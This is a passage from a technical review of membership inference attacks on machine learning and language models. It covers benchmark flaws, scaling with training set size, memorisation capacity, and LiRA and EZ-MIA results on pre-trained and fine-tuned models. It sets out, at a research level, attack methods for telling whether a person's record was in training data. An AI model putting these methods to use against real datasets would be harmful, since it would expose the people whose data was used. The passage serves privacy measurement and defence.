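Some attacks learn to recognise members from labelled examples, which can be easier to find when the training set is large. If a model was trained on most of the public web, its training data almost certainly includes popular old Wikipedia articles, whereas an outsider may be unable to name one patient in a small hospital dataset. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, consider it often feasible for an attacker to know part of the training data of publicly available models.

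However, the members an attacker already knows may not resemble the ones it wants to identify. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared three attacks that learn from labelled members with fifteen that do not, using OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The best attack of each kind had an average AUC of 0.68, and the attacks that learned from labels did worse on types of text they had not learned from. Knowing that a model trained on Wikipedia may therefore do little to help an attacker find out whether it trained on someone's private messages.

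### Non-members from after the cutoff date

Researchers who study a model they did not train rarely have a random set of records that its developer held back. Many therefore use older texts as members and texts written after the model's training cutoff as non-members. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events since the start of 2023. An attack can score well by estimating when a page was written.

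Duan and colleagues demonstrated the effect on the largest Pythia model (12 billion parameters). With members and non-members from the same period, an attack that compared the target model's loss with a reference model's had an AUC of 0.579 on Wikipedia text. When they replaced only the non-members, using articles created from August 2023 onwards, the AUC rose to 0.796. The newer articles contained names, events and phrases that were rare or absent in the training data, so the model predicted them less well. In these articles, 13.9% of seven-word sequences also occurred in the training data, compared with over 30% for ordinary non-members.

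Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested how well members could be identified without querying any model. For WikiMIA, they extracted the dates in each text and labelled the text a member if none was from 2023 or later. This found 52.3% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, while the best published attack had found 43.2%. A classifier that counts words, trained on 80% of the texts and tested on the rest, found 94.7%. Such blind baselines matched or beat the best published results on all eight datasets they examined, including these five.

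| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one later month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |

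Narrowing the gap in dates helps but does not solve the problem. When the members were all earlier arXiv papers, Das and colleagues could identify many of them because they cited nothing recent. Papers from February and March 2023 differed much less, but topics still changed. Those from March were about 25 times as likely to contain the term "GPT-4" or a template name for a conference with a deadline that month. Moving the whole test to later dates does not help. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) acknowledges that WikiMIA-24, an updated version with a later cutoff, probably has the same flaw.

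Formatting can also reveal members. The Gutenberg researchers had matched their books by original publication date, but Project Gutenberg had changed its standard preface between the two collections. For example, the ending of one link changed from ".htm" to ".html". In LAION-MI, the non-members' captions came from a translation program, so certain foreign characters appeared almost only in members' captions.

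An attack may still detect membership even if a blind baseline beats it. Its score may reflect both membership and these other differences, and the test can't separate them.

### Repairing the benchmarks

Filtering the non-members after the data is split can introduce a new bias. Suppose a rare document exists in two copies. If both land in the training set, a filter for duplicates removes one, but if both land in the test set, a filter that only compares the test set with the training set keeps both. Wang and colleagues use this example to explain why developers should remove duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it.

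Stricter filtering makes the bias worse. When Duan and colleagues discarded non-members that shared more than 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data, the loss-threshold attack's AUC on PubMed medical papers rose from 0.506 to 0.780. They warned against using this setup as a benchmark. In *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) later found that a word-counting classifier that never queried the model reached 0.783 on the filtered medical papers, so the filter alone could account for the attack's apparent success.

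Wang and colleagues avoid filtering by using a model saved partway through training. They count texts the model had already seen as members and texts due later in the same pass through the data as non-members. Because the developer shuffled the data before training, the two groups have the same distribution. On Pythia, blind baselines had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51. None of six published attacks did significantly better than guessing on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model the best AUC was 0.521. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members in each test, the standard error was about 0.013, so a small real effect could have gone unnoticed. The method works only if the developer publishes the training data, their order and copies of the model saved during training.

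Shi and colleagues instead selected members and non-members to match in wording and, where possible, in date and quality. Their blind baseline had an average AUC of 0.50, but the best attacks reached 0.68. These results differ from Wang and colleagues' partly because of the texts, since curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other data. Zlib, which had the best overall average among attacks that need no labelled members, scored 0.59 on ordinary pre-training text. The choice of non-members may also explain some of the difference, because Shi and colleagues kept only those that shared few word sequences with the training data. A blind baseline of 0.50 rules out differences in vocabulary, but not every difference that a language model could pick up. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs changed by up to 0.42.

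The coin flips in Banaei and colleagues' experiment are the strongest of these repairs because chance alone decides which document in each pair becomes a member, but they require repeating part of the training. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) proposes a less demanding alternative that treats membership like a medical treatment and statistically corrects for differences between members and non-members. Like similar corrections in medicine, this one probably depends on measuring the relevant differences.

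The problem also occurs with CLIP, a type of model that matches images with captions. When Gomez (2026), in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, tested attacks using non-members from the same distribution as the members, every published attack fell to an AUC of about 0.51. A high score on a large model therefore shouldn't count as evidence that the model leaks unless it is compared with a blind baseline.

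| Assumption | What breaks it at scale | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Data from the training distribution | Current attacks need about 2n similar records, and large web collections overlap with the training set | Reference models add little to the loss-threshold attack |
| Knowledge of the training recipe | Developers keep the data mixture and training details secret | The target and the reference differ on whole types of text, so false positives cluster in some of them |
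| Money to train reference models | Each reference model can cost as much as the target | The experiment uses a much smaller target, or only one or two reference models |
| Examples of every class | Some of the many classes are rare, confidential or illegal to hold | Reference models give the missing class almost no probability, and non-members in it look like members |
| A list of true members | Members are easy to name only for a few public sources | The attack works on those sources and weakens on others |
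| Clean non-members for the evaluation | No random held-out set exists, and substitutes differ in date, topic or format | A classifier that never queries the model does as well as the attack |

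## Predicting the effect of training set size

An attacker with good reference data, the training recipe and plenty of computing power still has to find the trace that one record leaves in the target model. That trace usually weakens as the training set grows. How fast it weakens is easiest to work out for the simplest model, an average.

### The trace of one record in an average

Suppose a hospital measures d features of each of n patients and publishes the average of every feature, μ̂. The features are independent, and each has a variance of 1 in the population. An attacker knows the population averages μ and one person's record x, and wants to know whether that person was among the n patients. The attacker computes an inner product:

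T = (x − μ) · (μ̂ − μ)

For each feature, this multiplies the person's deviation from the population average by the published average's deviation, and then adds up the d products.

If the person was not a patient, each product is zero on average, and so is T. An average over n patients has a variance of 1/n, and so does each product. The d variances add up to d/n, so chance alone typically moves T by about √(d/n).

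If the person was a patient, their own record makes up 1/n of the published average. This adds (x − μ) · (x − μ) / n to T, which is d/n on average, and leaves the noise almost unchanged. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

(d/n) / √(d/n) = √(d/n)

With 10,000 features and 100 patients, membership shifts T by 100 and the noise is 10, so the ratio of shift to noise is 10. With a million patients, the shift is 0.01 and the noise is 0.1, so the ratio is 0.1. Because T is a sum of many small terms, it roughly follows a bell curve, so this ratio determines how well the attack works.

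| Patients (n), with d = 10,000 | Signal-to-noise ratio | AUC | TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.99 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.76 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.28% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.14% |

A training set 100 times as large cuts each patient's share of the average by a factor of 100, but it cuts the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of only 10, because the other patients' deviations also cancel out more completely. The TPR drops about thirtyfold between 1,000 and 10,000 patients, but only halves between 100,000 and a million, where it is close to the 0.1% that guessing would achieve. A straight line through two measurements on small training sets therefore wouldn't reliably predict the TPR on larger ones.

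More features make the attack more effective. If the hospital enrols ten times as many patients and also measures ten times as many independent features, the attack works as well as before.

### Evidence from pooled DNA

In Homer and colleagues' attack, the features were points in the genome and the published averages were the frequencies of genetic variants in a pool. They compared distances instead of computing an inner product, and explored the limits mainly by simulation, with pools of up to 1,000 people. Visscher and Hill (2009), in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, worked out how the attack depends on the size of the pool. Their test is essentially the inner product on another scale, and its power depends on the same ratio, d/n. An attacker who knows the population frequencies needs

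d/n = (z₁ + z₂)²

where z₁ and z₂ are the points on a standard bell curve that correspond to the chosen FPR and TPR. An FPR of 5% with a TPR of 80% takes about six independent markers per person in the pool. An FPR of one in a million with a TPR of 99% takes about 50.

Independence matters because people inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so measuring a second point next to the first adds little information. Visscher and Hill estimate that the human genome has roughly 50,000 independent markers, however many points a laboratory measures. By their formula, an attacker could meet the lenient standard for pools of up to about 8,000 people and the strict one for pools of up to about 1,000. A hospital database may likewise have fewer independent attributes than columns, since many columns may record much the same thing.

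The size of the attacker's reference sample also limits the attack. If the attacker estimates the population frequencies from n* other people, the squared signal-to-noise ratio is multiplied by n*/(n + n*). Visscher and Hill simulated this with 50,000 markers and an FPR of about 5%.

| People in the reference sample | TPR, pool of 1,000 | TPR, pool of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Population frequencies known exactly | 100% | 71% |
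| 10,000 | 100% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 19% |
| 100 | 69% | 8% |

If the attacker's reference sample stays fixed in size while the target's data grow, the signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls faster. Once n is much larger than n*, it falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

A small reference sample can also make an attack look better than it is. In Visscher and Hill's simulations with a pool of 1,000 and a reference sample of 100, Homer and colleagues' statistic identified every member, but it also flagged 99.4% of non-members. The pool's frequencies contain less sampling error than the reference sample's, so almost everybody's DNA looks closer to the pool. In *Needles in the Haystack*, Braun, Rowe and colleagues (2009) tested the method on real genotypes and also found it difficult to set an accurate cutoff.

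A better statistic could not help an attacker much. Sankararaman and colleagues (2009) analysed the likelihood ratio test for this problem. *A community assessment of privacy preserving techniques for human genomes* explains that this test gives an upper bound on the power of any such attack. At each point in the genome, the test takes the logarithm of the ratio of the person's variant's frequency in one group to its frequency in the other, then sums these logarithms. When the two groups' frequencies are close, this sum is nearly the inner product, with each point's term divided by the variance at that point and a constant subtracted.

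Dwork and colleagues (2015) connected this line of work with differential privacy. Haghifam and colleagues credit them with the threshold of about n + n²ρ² features for a fully informed attacker, and the derivation above shows where it comes from. Added noise of size ρ raises the variance of each published average from 1/n to 1/n + ρ², and the signal-to-noise ratio becomes

√(d / (n + n²ρ²))

For 10,000 patients with 10,000 features each, noise of ρ = 0.1 lowers the ratio from 1 to 0.1. Enlarging the dataset to a million patients would give about the same protection.

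Genetic studies now protect their participants better because they are larger. For a study with 500,000 participants, 50,000 independent markers give a ratio of only about 0.3. Bacanu (2017), in *Sharing extended summary data from contemporary genetics studies*, concluded that sharing such data is unlikely to threaten participants' privacy. This is reasonable for averages over large groups, but it may not hold for neural networks, which can store far more about individual records than an average can.

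### The generalisation gap

Tobaben and colleagues found the same square-root decline in one idealised classifier that stores an average for each class, with examples per class in place of n. For a trained neural network, nobody can simply count the independent features that carry information about a record, but developers can measure the generalisation gap, which usually narrows as the training set grows.

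The proof that links the gap to membership advantage is short. Yeom and colleagues' attacker answers "non-member" with a probability equal to the loss divided by B, the largest possible loss, and therefore gives this answer for a share of non-members equal to the average loss on new data divided by B, and for a share of members equal to the average training loss divided by B. Subtracting one from the other gives

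advantage = generalisation gap / B

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, B is 1 and the advantage is training accuracy minus accuracy on new data. Jayaraman and colleagues' shopping model has accuracies of 100% and 71%, so this attacker's advantage is 0.29. If a larger training set brought the accuracies to 95% and 94%, the advantage would be 0.01.

Yeom and colleagues also derived a formula for models that predict a number, such as a drug dose, and whose errors follow a bell curve. The attacker calls a record a member if the model's error on it is smaller than the error at which the curves for members and non-members cross. The formula gives an advantage of about 0.05 if errors are typically 10% larger on new data than on training data, and 0.32 if they are twice as large.

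These results give only a lower bound on the leakage, since other attackers may do much better. The hospital's averages show how large the difference between attackers can be. If the loss is the squared distance between a person's record and the published averages, then with 100 patients and 10,000 features, the average loss is 9,900 for patients and 10,100 for other people. The inner product identifies patients almost perfectly, even though these losses differ by only 2%.

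A loss-threshold attack would miss most of this leakage, because people differ in how far they are from the average whether or not they were patients. If the features are normally distributed, these differences move the loss by about 140, so the gap of 200 gives a signal-to-noise ratio of only 1.4. With 10,000 patients, the gap shrinks to 2 and the ratio to 0.014, giving an AUC of 0.504. The inner product still has a ratio of 1 and an AUC of 0.76.

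In this example, the weaker attack also fades faster, in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. The failure of a loss-threshold attack on a larger training set is therefore poor evidence that better attacks fail too.

Yeom and colleagues designed a training method that deliberately leaks membership. It uses a secret key to generate a random-looking input and label from each training record, and adds this fake record to the training data. To test whether a person's record was used, an attacker with the key regenerates the fake input and checks whether the model returns the matching label. For a non-member, a model with ten classes would return that label by chance about one time in ten. With three keys, all three labels would match about one time in a thousand. Ordinary inputs almost never coincide with the fake ones, so the model's accuracy and generalisation gap barely change. The attack assumes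 a malicious supplier of closed-source training software, and few developers would train a model this way by accident. But it proves that a generalisation gap, however small, is not enough to show that a model is safe.

### How much a language model can memorise

Another way to predict the effect of training set size is to measure how much information about individual records a model can store. Morris and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity in *How much do language models memorize* by training language models on random token sequences. These sequences have no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them.

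Memorisation can be measured in bits. If each token is chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, one token takes 11 bits to store and a sequence of 64 tokens takes 704. If a trained model gives the sequence a higher probability than chance, a compression program that uses the model's predictions can store it in fewer bits, and the number of bits saved is the amount the model has memorised. Morris and colleagues trained GPT-type models on larger and larger random datasets until the total number of bits saved stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The 2026 conference version of the paper, *How much can language models memorize?*, gives the same estimate.

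At that rate, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can hold about 5.4 billion bits. That is nearly 300 bits per sequence if it trains on 18.9 million sequences, but only about 30 if it trains on 170.7 million. The researchers found that models trained on real text memorise until their capacity is full, then start to generalise and store less about particular training texts.

Morris and colleagues then trained hundreds of models, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, and fitted a law for the success of a loss-threshold attack. They measured success by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and TPR. When half of the tested records are members, flipping a coin gives an F1 of 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. With q as the number of 64-token training sequences per parameter, the law is

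F1 = ½ · (1 + 1.34 · σ(−33.14 · (q − 0.034)))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

The formula printed in the June 2025 version of the paper divides capacity by dataset size instead of the reverse, and two of its constants appear to be swapped. As printed, it would predict an almost perfect attack on a model with unlimited training data, which contradicts the experiments. The corrected form used here reproduces the predictions that Morris and colleagues tested on two larger models.

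| Parameters | Training sequences | Tokens per parameter | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 18.9 million | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1.5 billion | 76.8 million | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 billion | 170.7 million | 7 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 124 million | 1.5 million | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 124 million | 6.1 million | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 124 million | 13.6 million | 7 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

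The predictions are good at both ends of the curve and weaker in the middle, where it is steepest. The two models differ twelvefold in size but behave similarly at the same number of tokens per parameter, so training set size alone is not enough to predict the risk. On a model with 15 billion parameters, the 170.7 million sequences in the table would be only 0.7 tokens per parameter, and the law would predict an F1 of about 0.96 instead of 0.55.

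### Applying the law to larger systems

At 20 tokens per parameter, the law gives an F1 of 0.5001, which is indistinguishable from guessing. But the largest ratio in the table is 7, so this prediction depends on the shape of the fitted curve beyond the data. Under the law, each additional token per parameter reduces the remaining advantage by about 40%. In the hospital example, the advantage of a loss-threshold attack eventually falls in proportion to 1/n. If language models behaved like that, an F1 of 0.55 at 7 tokens per parameter would become about 0.52 at 20. An attack with an F1 of 0.5001 or 0.52 is weak on average, but the difference matters to someone who tests millions of records. The law is therefore good evidence that average success becomes low, but weaker evidence for the exact F1 at 20 tokens per parameter.

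F1, like AUC, can be near 0.5 even when a few members are badly exposed. The law also covers only the loss-threshold attack. LiRA could detect a smaller drop in loss because it tests each text separately, so researchers have to measure its success on large language models directly.

A longer text also gives an attacker more evidence of membership. A document of 6,400 tokens contains a hundred 64-token sequences, and an attacker can add up the weak evidence from each, as Homer and colleagues did with points in the genome. If the evidence from each sequence were independent, the signal-to-noise ratio would be ten times as high as for a single sequence. The real gain is probably smaller, because passages from the same document tend to be similarly easy or hard to predict.

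Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from their training text, so their law describes sequences that occur once in the dataset, but large web collections contain many repeated passages. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce more of their training text word for word as the number of copies rises and as the model gets larger. A passage that appears on hundreds of websites can therefore stay exposed in a model whose ratio of training tokens to parameters suggests little risk.

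Unusual records are another exception. In the hospital example, the signal-to-noise ratio for a particular person is their distance from the population average divided by √n. Someone ten times as far from the average as a typical patient is as exposed in a dataset of a million as a typical patient is in one of 10,000. Similarly, Morris and colleagues found that the sequences their language models memorised most tended to contain rare words, often from languages that were uncommon in the training data. More generally, *The Privacy Onion Effect* notes that models rarely leak the average record but often leak outliers.

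The order in which a model sees its training examples matters too. Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* that standard image, speech and language models gradually forget individual examples. They suggest that in very large training sets, records seen early may gain some privacy while those seen later lose some. Two documents that each appear once in the same training set may therefore carry different risks, although the law predicts the same F1 for both.

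## Measuring membership inference on language models

When an attack on a large language model does little better than guessing, the model may have kept almost no trace of individual texts, or the attack may be too weak to detect the trace that remains. In the second case, a better attack could expose people who seemed safe in the earlier test.

### Near-random results on Pythia

In 2024, Duan and colleagues compared five membership inference attacks on Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text from sources such as Wikipedia, GitHub and PubMed. They took members from the Pile's training split and non-members from its test split, and cut each text to at most 200 words.

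- The loss-threshold attack uses the model's average loss on the text.
- The reference attack subtracts the loss of one other public model, to allow for texts that are easy for any model.
- Zlib divides the loss by the size of the text after compression, because repetitive texts have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them.
- Min-k% averages over only the tokens that the model considered least likely.
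- The neighbourhood attack compares the text's loss with the losses on slightly altered copies.

The AUCs on the largest model were mostly close to 0.5.

| Source of text | Loss-threshold | Reference | Zlib | Min-k% | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.579 | 0.524 | 0.517 | 0.520 |
| PubMed | 0.506 | 0.559 | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.497 |
| GitHub | 0.678 | 0.559 | 0.690 | 0.683 | 0.660 |
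| Whole Pile | 0.513 | 0.558 | 0.515 | 0.521 | 0.511 |

Duan and colleagues gave three explanations: the large amount of training data, the small number of passes through it, and the wording that members and non-members share. To test the effect of the amount of data, they attacked copies of Pythia saved at different points in training. They always took the members from the latest 100 training steps, so that forgetting would not distort the comparison. For most of the models, AUC started near 0.5, rose over the next few thousand steps, and then gradually fell. To test the effect of repetition, they attacked another family of models, trained with different numbers of passes through the data. Attack success rose roughly linearly with the number of passes.

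The evidence that shared wording makes attacks harder is weaker. On average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in a PubMed non-member also occurred in the training data. The figure for GitHub was 77%, yet GitHub was the easiest source to attack. Filtering out the overlapping non-members raised the AUCs, but the filter itself could have caused the increase.

Overlap also matters because an attacker may not have the exact text. Duan and colleagues replaced about 5% of the tokens in member texts with words of similar meaning. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 10% of real non-members as members, the reference attack flagged only 8.2% of the altered Wikipedia texts and 4.0% of the altered scientific papers. These attacks would therefore usually miss a confidential memo if the attacker had a slightly different draft containing the same secret.

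### LiRA on models of up to a billion parameters

LiRA uses many reference models, but none of those five attacks does. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested LiRA's approach on language models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained over 4,000 models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on text from C4, a large collection of web pages. The models ranged from 10 million to about a billion parameters.

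Each model was trained on N texts drawn at random from a pool of 2N. Each text was therefore a member of the training set for about half of the models, and chance alone determined which texts were members for a given model. The largest training sets held 50 million texts, while earlier studies of strong attacks on language models had used fewer than 100,000.

The number of reference models made a large difference. Against a 140-million-parameter model trained on about 7 million texts, LiRA had an AUC of 0.594 with eight reference models, of which four were trained on any given text and four were not. With 128, its AUC was 0.678. Going from 128 to 256 improved it by only 0.2%, so Hayes and colleagues used 128 in their main experiments. RMIA had a higher AUC than LiRA with eight reference models (0.643) but a lower one with 128 (0.658).

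The choice of score mattered as much as the number of reference models. When the researchers gave LiRA the model's raw output scores instead of its loss, the AUC fell from 0.678 to 0.576, even with all 128 reference models. Someone who tried only the raw scores might have concluded that the model retained almost nothing from its training texts.

Hayes and colleagues then attacked models of different sizes, each trained for one pass over a dataset with 20 tokens per model parameter. This ratio comes from Chinchilla scaling, a widely used rule for dividing a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data.

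| Parameters | AUC of LiRA with 128 reference models |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.59 |
| 85 million | 0.70 |
| 140 million | 0.68 |
| 302 million | 0.69 |
| 489 million | 0.55 |
| 604 million | 0.65 |
| 1,018 million | 0.55 |

LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its average success was modest. Success varied across model sizes without a steady trend, although Hayes and colleagues had expected it to stay about level because the data grew in proportion to the model. Training settings may explain the variation better than size does. In a separate experiment, the 140-million-parameter model had an AUC of only 0.573 after one pass through a training set of the same size. The difference from 0.678 is about two-thirds of the whole range in the table, and Hayes and colleagues attribute it to variation between runs and to very different learning rates, which control how far each training step changes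 the model. The table is therefore good evidence that membership often remains detectable at 20 tokens per parameter, but poor evidence that billion-parameter models are safer than smaller ones.

### Training set size, model size and repetition

Adding data sometimes strengthened the attack. When Hayes and colleagues trained the 140-million-parameter model for one pass on 50,000 to 10 million texts, LiRA's AUC peaked at 0.753 near one million texts and was below 0.7 at both ends of the range. The AUC was probably low on the smallest sets because the model had hardly learned anything. At about 400 tokens per text, 50,000 texts provide only 20 million tokens. The same rise and fall appeared in the Pythia models as training progressed.

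A developer who ran a small pilot, training on 50,000 texts for one pass, and found a weak attack therefore could not assume that a million texts would be safer. Beyond the peak, more data did weaken the attack, as expected from the averages and the capacity law.

Hayes and colleagues trained models of several sizes on the same amount of data, about 8.3 million texts, and LiRA's TPR rose with model size at every FPR they examined. That is roughly 330 tokens per parameter for a 10-million-parameter model, but would be only about 3 for a billion-parameter model. The result therefore agrees with Morris and colleagues' finding that the ratio of data to parameters predicts the risk better than the amount of data does.

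Repetition had the largest effect of all.

| Parameters | Training texts | Passes | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | Full set at 20 tokens per parameter | 1 | 0.620 |
| 44 million | Half of that set | 2 | 0.744 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 1 | 0.573 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 10 | 0.797 |
| 140 million | 500,000 | 1 | 0.604 |
| 140 million | 500,000 | 2 | 0.864 |
| 140 million | 500,000 | 3 | 0.944 |
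| 140 million | 500,000 | 13 | about 1.00 |

The two 44-million-parameter models processed the same total number of tokens, so the higher AUC came from training on half as many texts twice as often. A developer who runs short of new text and trains on the same text twice could lose much of the protection that a large training set provides.

Repeating a document within one pass has a similar effect. When Banaei and colleagues reran OLMo 2 1B's final training stage, they inserted some scientific papers up to 32 times. The average gain in the model's predictions was almost exactly proportional to the number of copies. With the perfect reference model, an attacker could identify most of the papers at an FPR of 1% once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times.

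When Hayes and colleagues removed duplicates, which made up about 4% of C4, LiRA's AUC barely changed, from 0.683 to 0.680. This is weak evidence against removing duplicates, because an average over millions of texts would hardly change even if the few repeated ones became much less vulnerable to the attack. Duan and colleagues found lower AUCs on Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile than on those trained on the original.

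### Why a loss threshold misses the trace

At 20 tokens per parameter, Morris and colleagues' law predicts that a loss-threshold attack will do almost no better than guessing. LiRA reaches an AUC of up to 0.70 at the same ratio, which is compatible with this prediction because the two attacks are subject to different amounts of noise.

Suppose that training on a text lowers its loss by 0.02 per token, close to the average of 0.022 that Banaei and colleagues measured for documents the model had seen once. Suppose also that the usual loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 across texts, because some texts are much harder to predict than others, but that the loss on any one text has a standard deviation of only 0.04 across training runs (both figures are hypothetical). A loss-threshold attack compares losses across texts, so its signal-to-noise ratio is 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, and its AUC is 0.51. An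 attack that subtracts the text's usual loss leaves only the variation between training runs, which raises the ratio to 0.5 and the AUC to 0.64.

Length also helped LiRA, since the C4 texts averaged about 400 tokens, compared with 64 in Morris and colleagues' sequences.

Banaei and colleagues' experiment compares weak and strong attacks most directly, because it used the same model and documents for both. The model had already trained on about 4,000 tokens per parameter, and only the attacks with a reference model did much better than guessing, with an AUC of up to 0.767. A single exposure therefore left a detectable trace that the weaker attacks mostly missed, although extending the law to that many tokens per parameter would suggest there was none.

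This AUC is higher than any in the table of models trained at 20 tokens per parameter, but several features of the experiment made detection easier. The inserted documents averaged about 5,400 tokens per copy, each started at the beginning of a block of text that the model processed together, and all arrived in roughly the last 1% of training. The result therefore does not show that documents from the first four trillion tokens are equally exposed.

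Even within that last stage, the model partly forgot documents. Those inserted in the first 4,000 of roughly 24,000 training steps kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. But the higher learning rate early in the stage probably made their initial effect larger, and the final model showed little difference between documents inserted early and late.

An attack that uses a perfect reference model can still be improved. Banaei and colleagues also tried adjusting the evidence from each token for how widely the model's predictions varied at that token. This raised the TPR at an FPR of 1% from 3.8% to 8.8% with one cutoff for all documents, and from 16.5% to 31.4% with a separate cutoff for each type of document. The model and the reference were the same in every case, so the original scoring method had left much of the available evidence unused.

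### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning usually involves much less data than pre-training, and often several passes through it. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, measured the resulting leakage with EZ-MIA, the training-free attack that compares a fine-tuned model with the original at the tokens the fine-tuned model fails to predict. At each of these tokens, the attacker calculates how much fine-tuning changed the log-probability of the correct one:

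δₜ = log p(correct token; fine-tuned model) − log p(correct token; original model)

The score is the sum of the increases divided by the sum of the decreases, and a high score is evidence of membership. For example, if the increases add up to 3 and the decreases to 1, the score is 3.

Wrong predictions are informative because training has much more effect where the model gives the correct token a low probability. Each training step pushes up the correct token's score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The strength is 0.05 when p is 0.95, and 0.9 when p is 0.1.

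Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of GPT-2 on 10,000 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens for up to three epochs and kept the version with the lowest loss on separate validation data. At an FPR of 1%, EZ-MIA found 66.3% of members, while the simpler loss-threshold attack found 4.1%. EZ-MIA had an AUC of 0.984, compared with 0.725 for the loss-threshold attack.

Ilić and colleagues measured the effect of training set size by fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on up to 250,000 passages. The reference attack in this table subtracts the original model's loss over the whole passage.

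| Members | AUC, loss-threshold | AUC, reference | AUC, EZ-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.583 | 0.684 | 0.870 |
| 50,000 | 0.562 | 0.629 | 0.797 |
| 250,000 | 0.542 | 0.595 | 0.724 |

All three attacks weakened fairly slowly as the training set grew 25-fold. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.870 corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1.6, and 0.724 to about 0.84. The ratio therefore roughly halved, as it did for the other two attacks. Under the square-root rule for averages, it would have fallen to a fifth.

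If this slower decline continued, EZ-MIA would still have an AUC of about 0.59 at 25 million passages. Three measurements on one model are too few to support this extrapolation, but they do show that a quarter of a million training texts did not make this model safe. Using only the weaker loss-threshold attack would have been misleading, because its AUC on the largest set was 0.542, close to Duan and colleagues' results on pre-trained models.

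The fine-tuning method mattered more than the size of the set. The Qwen experiment used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. Ilić and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on news articles from the XSum dataset, using 10,000 members each time.

| Model | TPR at 1% FPR, full fine-tuning | TPR at 1% FPR, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
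| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA gave a lot of protection, but less on the larger models. Ilić and colleagues tested only one LoRA configuration, so settings that train more parameters might leak more. They also did not repeat the test of training set size with full fine-tuning, so the AUC could be much higher than 0.724 for a hospital that fully fine-tuned a model on 250,000 notes.

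The hospital also cannot use Morris and colleagues' law to predict the risk. The 250,000 passages provide only about 0.02 tokens per parameter, a ratio at which the law predicts a nearly perfect loss-threshold attack, but the actual attack was barely better than guessing. The law describes models trained from scratch, whereas a few passes of LoRA fine-tuning do not come close to filling the model's capacity.

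### Larger models and the models people use

Shi and colleagues attacked the largest models in these controlled comparisons, the OLMo 2 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters. Zlib, their best attack without labelled members, was somewhat more successful on larger models.

| Parameters | AUC of Zlib, pre-training text | AUC of Zlib, text from all training stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.63 |
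| 7 billion | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 13 billion | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 32 billion | 0.61 | 0.72 |

Shi and colleagues say the overall results level off at 32 billion parameters, and they found similar patterns on OLMo 3 and two other model families. Their choice of non-members with little overlap may have raised these AUCs. The increase with size is harder to explain that way, because they tested the attack on closely matched texts at each size. None of their attacks trained reference models as LiRA does, so the results don't set an upper limit on what a stronger attack could find.

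Many models in use are far larger. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released with public weights in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, around 30 times as many as the largest OLMo 2 model and a thousand times as many as the largest model that Hayes and colleagues attacked with LiRA. Commercial developers often keep the size of their models and the composition of their training data secret, so outsiders cannot calculate the ratio of tokens to parameters.

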